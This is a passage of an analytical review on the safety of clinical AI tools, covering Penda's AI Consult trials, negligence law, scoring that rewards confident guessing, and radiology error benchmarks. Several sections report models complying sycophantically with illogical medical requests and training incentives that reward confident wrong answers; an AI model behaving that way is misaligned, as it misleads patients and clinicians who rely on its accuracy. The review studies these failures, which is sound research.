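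At least part of the harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 visits. In 118 visits, the tool fully or partly removed a risk in the clinician's first notes. If every change mattered equally, the tool would have done more good than harm. It would have done more harm than good if the average harmful change was more than about 1.8 times as serious as the average risk removed. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the two severities on a common scale. They followed up the harmful recommendations and found no resulting injuries, but their study had no comparison group.

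Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge red signals. Korom and colleagues studied this version between January and April 2025, in almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

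In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These gains required considerable effort from Penda, whose managers coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

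OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped write it. The blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but the physicians judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

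The study also recorded two deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The software had generated red alerts, but the clinician couldn't see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the software, although its alerts were unreliable at that stage and may never have appeared. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three other cases it failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a pregnant woman received a drug unsuitable for the first trimester.

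The later trial measured the effect on patients more directly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

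Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups came from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group. This is weak evidence that the tool helped patients, because the benefit appears only after adjustment and could be due to chance.

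The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, which reviewers were more likely to rate as appropriate. Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's outputs linked to red alerts and judged 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The rate in the safety study was 7.8%, but the researchers had changed both the tool and the way they sampled its advice, so the difference doesn't show that the tool became safer.

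None of the three studies can show how often the tool causes rare, severe harm. Reviewers in the trial attributed no serious adverse event to it, but zero events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. That rate could mean about 250 patients seriously harmed across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death would take more than 100,000 patients. They also excluded people who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, so the trial contained fewer of the most dangerous cases than the clinics see.

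Rare benefits are equally hard to measure. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who says the tool helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One such patient would hardly change the trial's failure rate.

### Whether improvement reaches everyone

The argument that better models improve everywhere has less direct support. Korom and colleagues found no type of error that was more common with the tool, and no obvious trend in its benefit between urgent and minor cases. They also found no evidence that the effect varied with patients' age, sex or time of visit. These results count against the worry that the tool helped most patients by making care worse for some large group.

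However, both studies compared care with and without one model, so neither shows what happens when a better model replaces an older one. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and show less bias, but they did not test any. The patient groups were also broad. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would have appeared about once. Researchers would need tests designed to measure whether a more accurate model makes fewer dangerous errors.

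Subbaswamy and colleagues added training data aimed at the worst-performing subgroup, and results improved both there and overall. A general improvement in a model, however, might come mostly from common conditions.

### Who bears the harm

Total expected harm can fall even when some patients become worse off. Suppose a tool prevents 30 serious errors among 9,900 patients with common conditions but causes 20 among 100 patients with a rare one. There are ten fewer serious errors overall, but the average risk rises by 20 percentage points for patients with the rare condition and falls by only about 0.3 points for the others. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects to this kind of trade, in which ethnic minorities or people with rare diseases might bear extra risk for the benefit of everyone else.

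Rejecting the tool would also harm people, since ten more would suffer serious errors. If doctors can recognise the rare patients in advance, they can avoid this trade-off by using the tool only for everyone else. A hospital could make this a rule by choosing the system with the lowest expected harm, provided that no identifiable group does worse than under existing care. Azhir and colleagues propose a corresponding floor for common patients. The rule would not protect members of a hidden subgroup, because nobody would know to check on them.

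When many hospitals share one system, they can also all make the same error. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, report that by May 2025 more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek, a family of language models that hospitals can run on their own computers. Suppose each of 820 hospitals sees one patient a year with a certain rare disease. If their doctors independently miss it 30% of the time, about 246 patients will go undiagnosed. If all the hospitals rely on a single model that has a 30% chance of being unable to recognise the disease, the expected number is still 246, but the actual number will be either 0 or 820.

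These situations differ once patients seek a second opinion, even though their expected harm is equal in a simple calculation. Two independent doctors would both miss the disease 9% of the time, whereas two hospitals using the same model would both miss it 30% of the time. Real hospitals' errors would overlap less, because they use different versions and instructions, and some of the 820 hospitals use DeepSeek for administration or research.

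A shared system is also easier to correct. After clinicians complained that AI Consult asked for tests Penda's clinics didn't offer, Penda changed its instructions and the requests stopped. Retraining every clinician out of a bad habit would have taken much longer. But someone must first notice the error, and a hospital that sees a disease once a year may treat a missed diagnosis as an isolated mistake.

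### Negligence and the better average

If a system makes fewer errors than the average doctor, a doctor who ignores it might seem careless. In 2019, Froomkin and others predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use demonstrably better machines for some kinds of diagnosis. Berz argues that, in English law, a system's better average performance does not by itself make a doctor negligent for declining to use it or follow its advice.

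English courts ask whether a doctor acted reasonably. Under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. Judges consider how likely and serious the harm was, the cost of preventing it, and the social value of the activity. This resembles a calculation of expected harm, but it concerns one doctor's decision about one patient.

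Berz gives several reasons why an average cannot settle that decision. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it. The patient may differ from those the system was tested on, and the doctor often cannot check. Accuracy also affects only the size of the risk, which is one of the factors a court weighs.

The two-system example also supports this conclusion. Even where B does less harm overall, only 90 of its 585 alerts (about 15%) are correct. A doctor who examined a flagged patient and found good reason to doubt the alert would usually be right. The hospital could therefore sensibly adopt B even though its doctors should not follow every alert.

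Berz accepts that doctors could come to have a duty to use or follow a system. Regulators would have to approve the system, and a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, would have to endorse it. Doctors would also need to know its limits and understand, in clinical terms, why it gave a particular recommendation. They would then have to justify departing from its advice with more than general unease, for instance by showing that the patient was unlike those the system was designed for. But a doctor who followed advice that contradicted the clinical signs might also be negligent.

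Berz's argument applies to diagnostic software that finds patterns in data. It leaves out generative AI, so it doesn't directly cover tools such as AI Consult, and courts in other countries may take a different approach. But it gives unusual patients some protection that a hospital's calculation of overall benefit might not. Berz argues that if doctors know a system performs worse for a group their patient belongs to, they may have a legal duty to tell the patient.

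## The view that scoring and training reward confident guessing

People who hold either of the previous two views can argue about how much each error should count without asking why the system makes it. Kalai and colleagues ask why a language model confidently states a wrong date or diagnosis instead of saying that it doesn't know. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, makes some false statements hard to avoid. Developers then judge the finished model by tests on which a guess may earn a point but admitting doubt never does, so they have little reason to train the model to stop guessing.

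Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out the mathematics in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the version *Nature* published in April 2026 adds an experiment. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech. They call plausible false statements "hallucinations", the field's usual term. Their argument doesn't apply directly to risk scores such as ADNEX, which return a probability for every patient.

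### How pretraining leads to false statements

A base model, which has been through pretraining only, assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Kalai and colleagues assume that all its training text is true, which favours the model, and show that it will still produce errors. They compare generating a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid. A base model that is bad at judging will also make errors when it generates.

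Suppose the question is in which year a doctor first described a certain rare syndrome. There is one right year and perhaps a hundred plausible wrong ones. Half of the statements in the judging task are true and occur as often as they do in the training text. The other half are false statements picked at random. The base model itself can act as the judge. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous responses, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

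err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a response generated by the base model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model misjudges in the "is it valid?" task.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous responses.
- δ is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the cut-off of 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output that does.

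If the model misjudges 10% of the statements, there are 100 erroneous responses for each valid one, and δ is 0.02, then at least 17% of the responses it generates will be errors (2 × 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.02).

The proof starts from the fact that twice err_iiv equals the share of the training text below the cut-off plus the share of erroneous responses above it. Each erroneous response above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so these responses make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all erroneous responses. The shares of the model's output and of the training text that fall below the cut-off differ by at most δ. There are at most |V| valid responses below the cut-off, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

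Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of miscalibration. Checking that δ is small is a much weaker test than those used for a risk score, because it uses a single cut-off. A model that gave every response the same probability would pass. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output had probabilities above the cut-off, raising all of those probabilities slightly would lower the loss, so training would tend to raise them. A base model that made no errors on statements it could not judge would therefore have to be poorly calibrated.

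The bound gives no information when there are few wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, so the bound can't rise above zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions with one right answer. With four options, as in many medical exams, the error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest rate of misjudgement that any model of the same type could achieve.

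### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A drug's side effects often resemble those of related drugs, so a model can infer some that it never read about. But it cannot infer a clinical trial's registration number or a stranger's birthday, which is the preprint's main example.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues draw on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. It similarly estimates how often a question will concern a fact absent from the data. The base model's error rate on patternless facts is at least about this high. If 20% of the examples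 are birthdays that appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The corrections are large unless the training set is very large. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million, while for 10,000 the bound gives no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be made much stronger.

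Singletons are probably more common in text about rare diseases than in text about diabetes, but the preprint doesn't measure their rate for any medical subject. Because of this, and because diagnosis relies heavily on patterns, the theorem can't be converted into an error rate for rare diseases. Kalai and colleagues list other sources of error that may matter more for these diseases, including questions unlike those in the training data and mistakes in the training text.

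Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how many facts appeared once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. One might expect a rise twice as steep from the singleton rate alone, but the theory subtracts miscalibration from that rate, and miscalibration also rose.

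They then trained two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, small language models from 2019, on invented biographies. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% but made the model less calibrated. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have improved it slightly. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. These results support the predicted link between rare facts and errors, though in models far smaller than those clinicians use in 2026. Two of the researchers who developed the theory, Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reviewed the paper.

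### Why a guess beats an admission of doubt

Patients and doctors rarely use base models. Developers first give these models further training, called post-training, which can teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining alone therefore can't explain why finished products still make confident errors. The researchers attribute these errors mainly to how developers score models.

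Right-or-wrong scoring gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by answering. Any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday.

If each wrong answer instead loses *L* points, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Suppose a model is 60% confident that a patient with fever, joint pain and a rash has lupus. It can name lupus, or abstain and ask for a blood test.

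| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for answering at 60% | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Scoring by plain accuracy rewards it for naming lupus, although four in ten such patients would get the wrong diagnosis.

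A small penalty for wrong answers may not be enough to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues mention NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools, which awards four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. *L* is therefore 0.25, and answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 20%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a candidate who knows nothing still gains slightly, on average, by guessing. Blind guessing would lose marks on average only if the penalty were more than a third of the marks for a right answer.

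These thresholds hold only if abstaining carries no penalty. In a clinic, abstaining may delay treatment or send a patient to a specialist who has no appointments for months. If abstaining loses *c* points, answering has the higher expected score when *p* is greater than (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 3 and *c* at 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, and the model should name lupus rather than abstain. A test that sets *c* to zero for every case could reward a system for referring patients who needed an immediate decision.

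### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. Each question would include an open rubric that states how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because an error loses three points and "I don't know" earns zero. For any confidence threshold *t*, the penalty for an error is *t*/(1 − *t*). The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.

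They want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer because a hidden penalty favors cautious models if it is large and models that guess more if it is small, and developers will disagree about which is fair. When the penalty is stated, one model can do well at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without needing the model to state a percentage. The model still needs some usable measure of its own uncertainty, which medical abstention tests examine directly.

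The preprint also reviews ten widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. None of the ten is specifically medical, but medical exam benchmarks usually have the same flaw in their scoring.

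Retrieval gives a language model passages from outside sources before it answers, which can reduce errors by supplying missing facts. But when the search finds nothing useful, scoring on accuracy alone still rewards guessing over not answering.

Open rubrics don't address the main complaint of Azhir and colleagues, though, because a fixed penalty, like average accuracy, treats every wrong answer alike. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the user and the purpose. That is reasonable for a general-purpose test but less persuasive for a medical one, where clinicians already rank errors by severity. A hospital could set the penalty *L* at 1 for questions about benign skin marks and 9 for questions about chest pain, and state it in each question.

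### What changes when errors cost points

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. The following table applies different penalties to these figures.

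| Penalty for an error | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A program that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

o4-mini ranks first on plain accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors as the newer model. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. The newer model also scores below zero once the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer, so it still guesses too often for any setting where mistakes are serious. The published figures don't show how either model would have answered if it had been told about a penalty.

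The experiment in *Nature* applies the same idea to four leading models. According to its published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the researchers asked the models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining, and used a language model to grade the answers. They also tried a consistency check as a remedy, which reduced errors but lowered plain accuracy, so a developer who added it would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. Without the check, the models scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. A negative score at *L* = 3 means more than one wrong answer for every three right ones, and each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

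The experiment shows that common scoring methods can penalise a remedy that works, but it doesn't measure an error rate for medicine. SimpleQA answers are isolated facts, usually a name, number or date, whereas a diagnosis combines many findings and often allows more than one reasonable next step. The experiment also predates newer models published by late 2026, which may abstain more often.

### Training on human preferences

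Tests of accuracy are only one possible source of a fluency incentive. Many developers also train models on human preferences, usually as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A human rater chooses the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers raters will like.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

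Training on raters' approval rewards confident errors whenever raters can't check the facts. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and half of the wrong answers that sound assured. If a model is right 60% of the time, raters will approve 80% of its assured answers, so "I don't know" would need an approval rate above 80% to earn more reward. If the model is right only 20% of the time, raters will still approve 60% of its assured answers.

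Raters do seem to favour confident answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty in preference ratings of the kind used in training. But this preference may depend on what people are asked to do. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, had 193 people try to provoke false statements from language models and then rate the models from −1 to +1. Participants gave an average of 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for presenting information without misleading them. People who are looking for mistakes may be less swayed by a confident tone, although the study didn't check whether the answers were true.

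Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training can also reduce some errors, making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also reproduce OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after post-training. At least some of that model's overconfidence therefore arose after pretraining. The charts can't show whether human preferences, accuracy scores or another part of post-training caused it.

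### Sycophancy in medical requests

A model trained to please people may also agree with them when they are wrong, which is called sycophancy. Müller and colleagues cite work by Sharma and others that found sycophancy in five deployed assistants. Sycophancy differs from guessing because the model may have the knowledge it needs and still write something false.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with drug names in *When helpfulness backfires*. Many medicines have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The researchers first confirmed that the models could match the names. They then asked the models to write a note telling patients that one of the two had new side effects and that they should take the other instead, which makes no sense because both are the same drug. OpenAI's GPT models complied every time, and the most resistant of the five models,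 a version of Llama 3, complied in 42% of cases.

The models did much better when the researchers told them that they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first. The best of them then refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Further training on examples of illogical requests also increased refusals, without a marked loss on general benchmarks. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates may not hold for current systems. But the study does show that a model can contradict a medical fact on request even when it can recall that fact correctly. Related experiments place invented facts in a patient's case, with nothing to suggest that they are false.

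An open rubric for exam questions would probably miss this problem. The models in the drug-name test could identify the drugs, so they would have answered an exam question about them correctly and with high confidence. Testers would have to include requests from mistaken users and give models credit for correcting them.

### Training for warmth

Companies may also want a chatbot to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write warmer answers and compared each with its original version. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

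The researchers also used the same method to train some models to be colder, and found no comparable loss of reliability. The additional training is therefore unlikely to explain the errors. The warmer models largely kept their scores on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that checked only those scores would not have noticed a problem.

This is better causal evidence than most of the evidence on scoring, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. It supports the broad claim that rewarding a pleasing style can increase confident errors. It gives less support to Kalai and colleagues' specific claim about benchmarks, since the models became worse without any change in how accuracy was scored. Commercial developers may train for warmth in other ways and correct for its side effects, so the effect in their products could be much larger or smaller.

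### Does the incentive explain the errors?

The mathematical bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can change both their calibration and how often they abstain. A high singleton rate in the pretraining data therefore doesn't mean that a hospital's chatbot must make errors at that rate. Kalai and colleagues themselves describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models.

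The argument about guessing is also mathematically sound, since a model trained to maximise plain accuracy should never abstain. It can explain the behaviour of real products only to the extent that developers train models on tests scored this way, or use the scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do this, citing how widely leaderboards use accuracy, but they don't measure how much. Measuring it would require evidence from inside the companies, such as records of versions that developers rejected for abstaining too often.

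OpenAI's own comparison shows that developers can resist the incentive. On SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, released only months later, abstained on 52%, even though most leaderboards still rewarded plain accuracy. The newer model lost two points of accuracy and would rank lower on that test, which a defender of the theory could cite as support. But a developer can evidently accept such a loss, so the persistence of confident errors depends partly on what companies choose to prioritise.

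Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination has a more basic cause than scoring. They argue that no language model can avoid it, because of limits on what any computer program can do. In their main proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong at least once.

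This proof has little bearing on medicine. It defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers, whereas the cause of a patient's fever doesn't depend on a model's output. It also doesn't show how often errors occur. The proof counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues count it as valid, which is why they can say that hallucinations are avoidable. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these definitions.

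The same paper claims in a second theorem that every model fails on infinitely many questions. The printed proof matches question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it shows only one failure per model. Matching the questions to a list that returns to each model infinitely often would fix the proof. The paper also discusses problems that no program can solve in every case, such as determining whether another program will ever stop running. A model can avoid false statements about these problems by abstaining, but it will then leave some questions unanswered.

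Mohsin and colleagues also list right-or-wrong scoring as a cause of hallucination, so their account is partly compatible with that of Kalai and colleagues. Preference training is the stronger rival explanation in practice. It also predicts confident wrong answers, and it explains sycophancy, which the incentive to guess does not. New scoring rules should help if benchmarks are the main cause, but if raters are, developers need raters who can check the facts and are willing to reward well-founded doubt.

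### How to isolate the incentive

An experiment could separate these explanations by training identical copies of one base model and varying only the reward. Every copy would get the same examples of how to abstain, the same questions and the same amount of training. One group of copies would earn points for accuracy alone. A second would lose three points for each error, with the penalty stated in the question. A third would learn from the preferences of raters who couldn't check the answers, and a fourth from raters who could.

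The researchers would then test every copy on new clinical cases, including some with essential findings removed. They would first require an answer to every case, to check that the copies had similar medical knowledge, and then allow abstention and count the confident errors. If scoring is a major cause, the copies trained for plain accuracy should make more confident errors than those trained with a penalty. If unverified preferences matter more, the third group should do worst.

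In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) came close to running the scoring half of this experiment. They trained some language models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and others with a reward that also depended on stated confidence. The second reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence loses a full point, and one given with 50% confidence loses a quarter of a point. On average, a model scores best under this rule by stating its true chance of being right. Ordinary training made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it with no loss of accuracy.

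That result is direct evidence that the training reward affects overconfidence. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in commercial medical systems comes from the training reward, because the researchers used small models and general questions. It also doesn't test whether leaderboards influence developers. To test that, a company could save many versions of a model during training, choose one by plain accuracy and another by its score at *L* = 3, and compare them on cases it hadn't used to choose them.

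A clinical version would need many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between confident-error rates of 10% and 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 cases per group, assuming that each group saw different cases. If the rate of severe errors fell from 1% to 0.8%, they would need about 35,000 per group. Giving every copy the same cases would reduce these numbers.

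## Does a more accurate system make fewer dangerous errors?

More accurate systems usually make fewer high-risk errors, but the link is weaker among the best systems, and existing tests are too small to show whether it holds for very rare failures. A system's rate of high-risk errors is its overall error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that are high-risk. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% and one error in five is still high-risk, high-risk errors fall from 2.0% to 1.6% of cases. If the high-risk share grows to 30%, they rise to 2.4%.

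To learn whether a higher score means less danger, researchers have to measure accuracy and harm in the same systems on the same cases. Critics of accuracy often make a different point, that systems with excellent scores still make dangerous mistakes. For example, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a way to score harm in medical answers, contrasts benchmark scores of up to 95% with a finding that physicians judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to real patients unsafe.

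### Two hundred radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, separated dangerous errors from other errors using RadSaFE-200, a test of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions that describe the images in words. The researchers took 169 questions from earlier sets, and a radiologist wrote the other 31 from published cases. Before any model ran, the same radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and marked 289 as high-risk. These were in 138 of the questions, so a wrong answer to any of the other 62 could not count as dangerous.

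The researchers ran 34 openly available models in March and April 2026, from tiny ones with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 685 billion. Each model answered every question under six conditions:

- Closed-book: the model saw only the question and its options.
- Clean evidence: it also saw a short explanation, typically about 32 words, of why the right answer was right.
- Conflict evidence: the explanation included one extra, distracting sentence.
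- Standard retrieval: a program looked up passages once in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- Agentic retrieval: a program split the question into parts, searched Radiopaedia for each option and wrote a report on what it found.
- Long context: the researchers filled the model's input with as many retrieved passages as it could hold.

The table gives averages over the 34 models. The last column divides high-risk errors by all errors.

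| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| Long context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

Clean evidence made every model more accurate and less dangerous. The radiologist who wrote the explanation already knew the answer, so no hospital could reproduce this condition. Wind and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. The average model still made a high-risk error on about five of the 200 questions.

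The main evidence that a system can become more accurate without becoming safer comes from comparing agentic retrieval with standard retrieval. With agentic retrieval, the average model got about four more questions right but made one or two more high-risk errors. High-risk errors that a model repeated consistently also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. However, agentic retrieval led to fewer answers that contradicted the clean evidence and slightly fewer "unsafe" answers, a stricter label for options that directly support unsafe care. The researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance. They also gave all 34 models the same report on each question, so a few misleading reports could account for the whole increase in high-risk errors.

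The paper's title suggests a wider split than these averages support. The high-risk share of errors stayed between 40% and 47% in all six conditions. About 43% of the wrong options were labeled high-risk, so when the models erred, they chose dangerous options roughly as often as if they had picked wrong options at random. Across the six conditions, the correlation between accuracy and high-risk errors is about −0.99, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Most of that correlation comes from the two conditions with written explanations. Among the other four it is about −0.6, and four points are too few for a firm conclusion.

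The labels are also uncertain. A second radiologist independently labelled all the options and agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. He tended to call more options high-risk. Under his labels, more of the wrong answers would probably count as dangerous, which would bring the high-risk rate closer to the overall error rate.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on the model. In their analysis, the deployment condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, for 8%. But two of the six conditions nearly explained the answer, which inflates the 45%. The 8% leaves out differences between large and small models of the same family, which fall into the 43% of variation that neither the condition, the family nor their combination explains.

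The panel included no closed commercial models, such as those from Anthropic or OpenAI, and it mixed recent models with small or old ones that few hospitals would choose. Its averages therefore aren't estimates of error rates for the leading systems of late 2026. Stronger models made fewer dangerous errors. Eight models the researchers chose for a further experiment averaged 79.3% accuracy and a 9.4% high-risk error rate without evidence, both better than the full panel.

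### The fifteen worst questions

Fifteen questions, 7.5% of the test, accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors in the closed-book condition. On each one, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On the worst, a question about a child's brain imaging, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. Chance could not have produced this cluster if high-risk errors had been equally likely on every question.

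Nearly all of the fifteen questions asked for a diagnosis, and on many of them most models chose the same wrong one. The models may have learned the same misleading association from similar training text. A faulty answer key, or a description that leaves out what a radiologist would see in the image, could also produce this pattern. Someone would have to review the questions to tell these explanations apart.

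This clustering limits what a hospital can gain by consulting several models. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models and had each group vote, but on average the groups did no better than their best member. All three models in a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions when given no evidence and on 6.5% with standard retrieval. If three models each erred independently on 20% of questions and picked evenly among three wrong options, they would all pick the same wrong one about 0.1% of the time.

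A small rise in average accuracy may therefore leave the most dangerous errors uncorrected. A developer could improve a model on the other 185 questions without reducing the high-risk errors on these fifteen. Correcting the fifteen would raise average accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points but could remove almost half of the high-risk errors.

### Advice on real consultations

A multiple-choice question can't reveal that a system left out an essential step, because the right answer is always among the options. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested for omissions by asking models what to do next for a patient. They have since revised the work with newer models, and the figures here come from the 2026 versions unless stated otherwise. They built and scored the test as follows:

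1. They chose 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Physicians also wrote ten altered versions of each, making 1,100 tasks.
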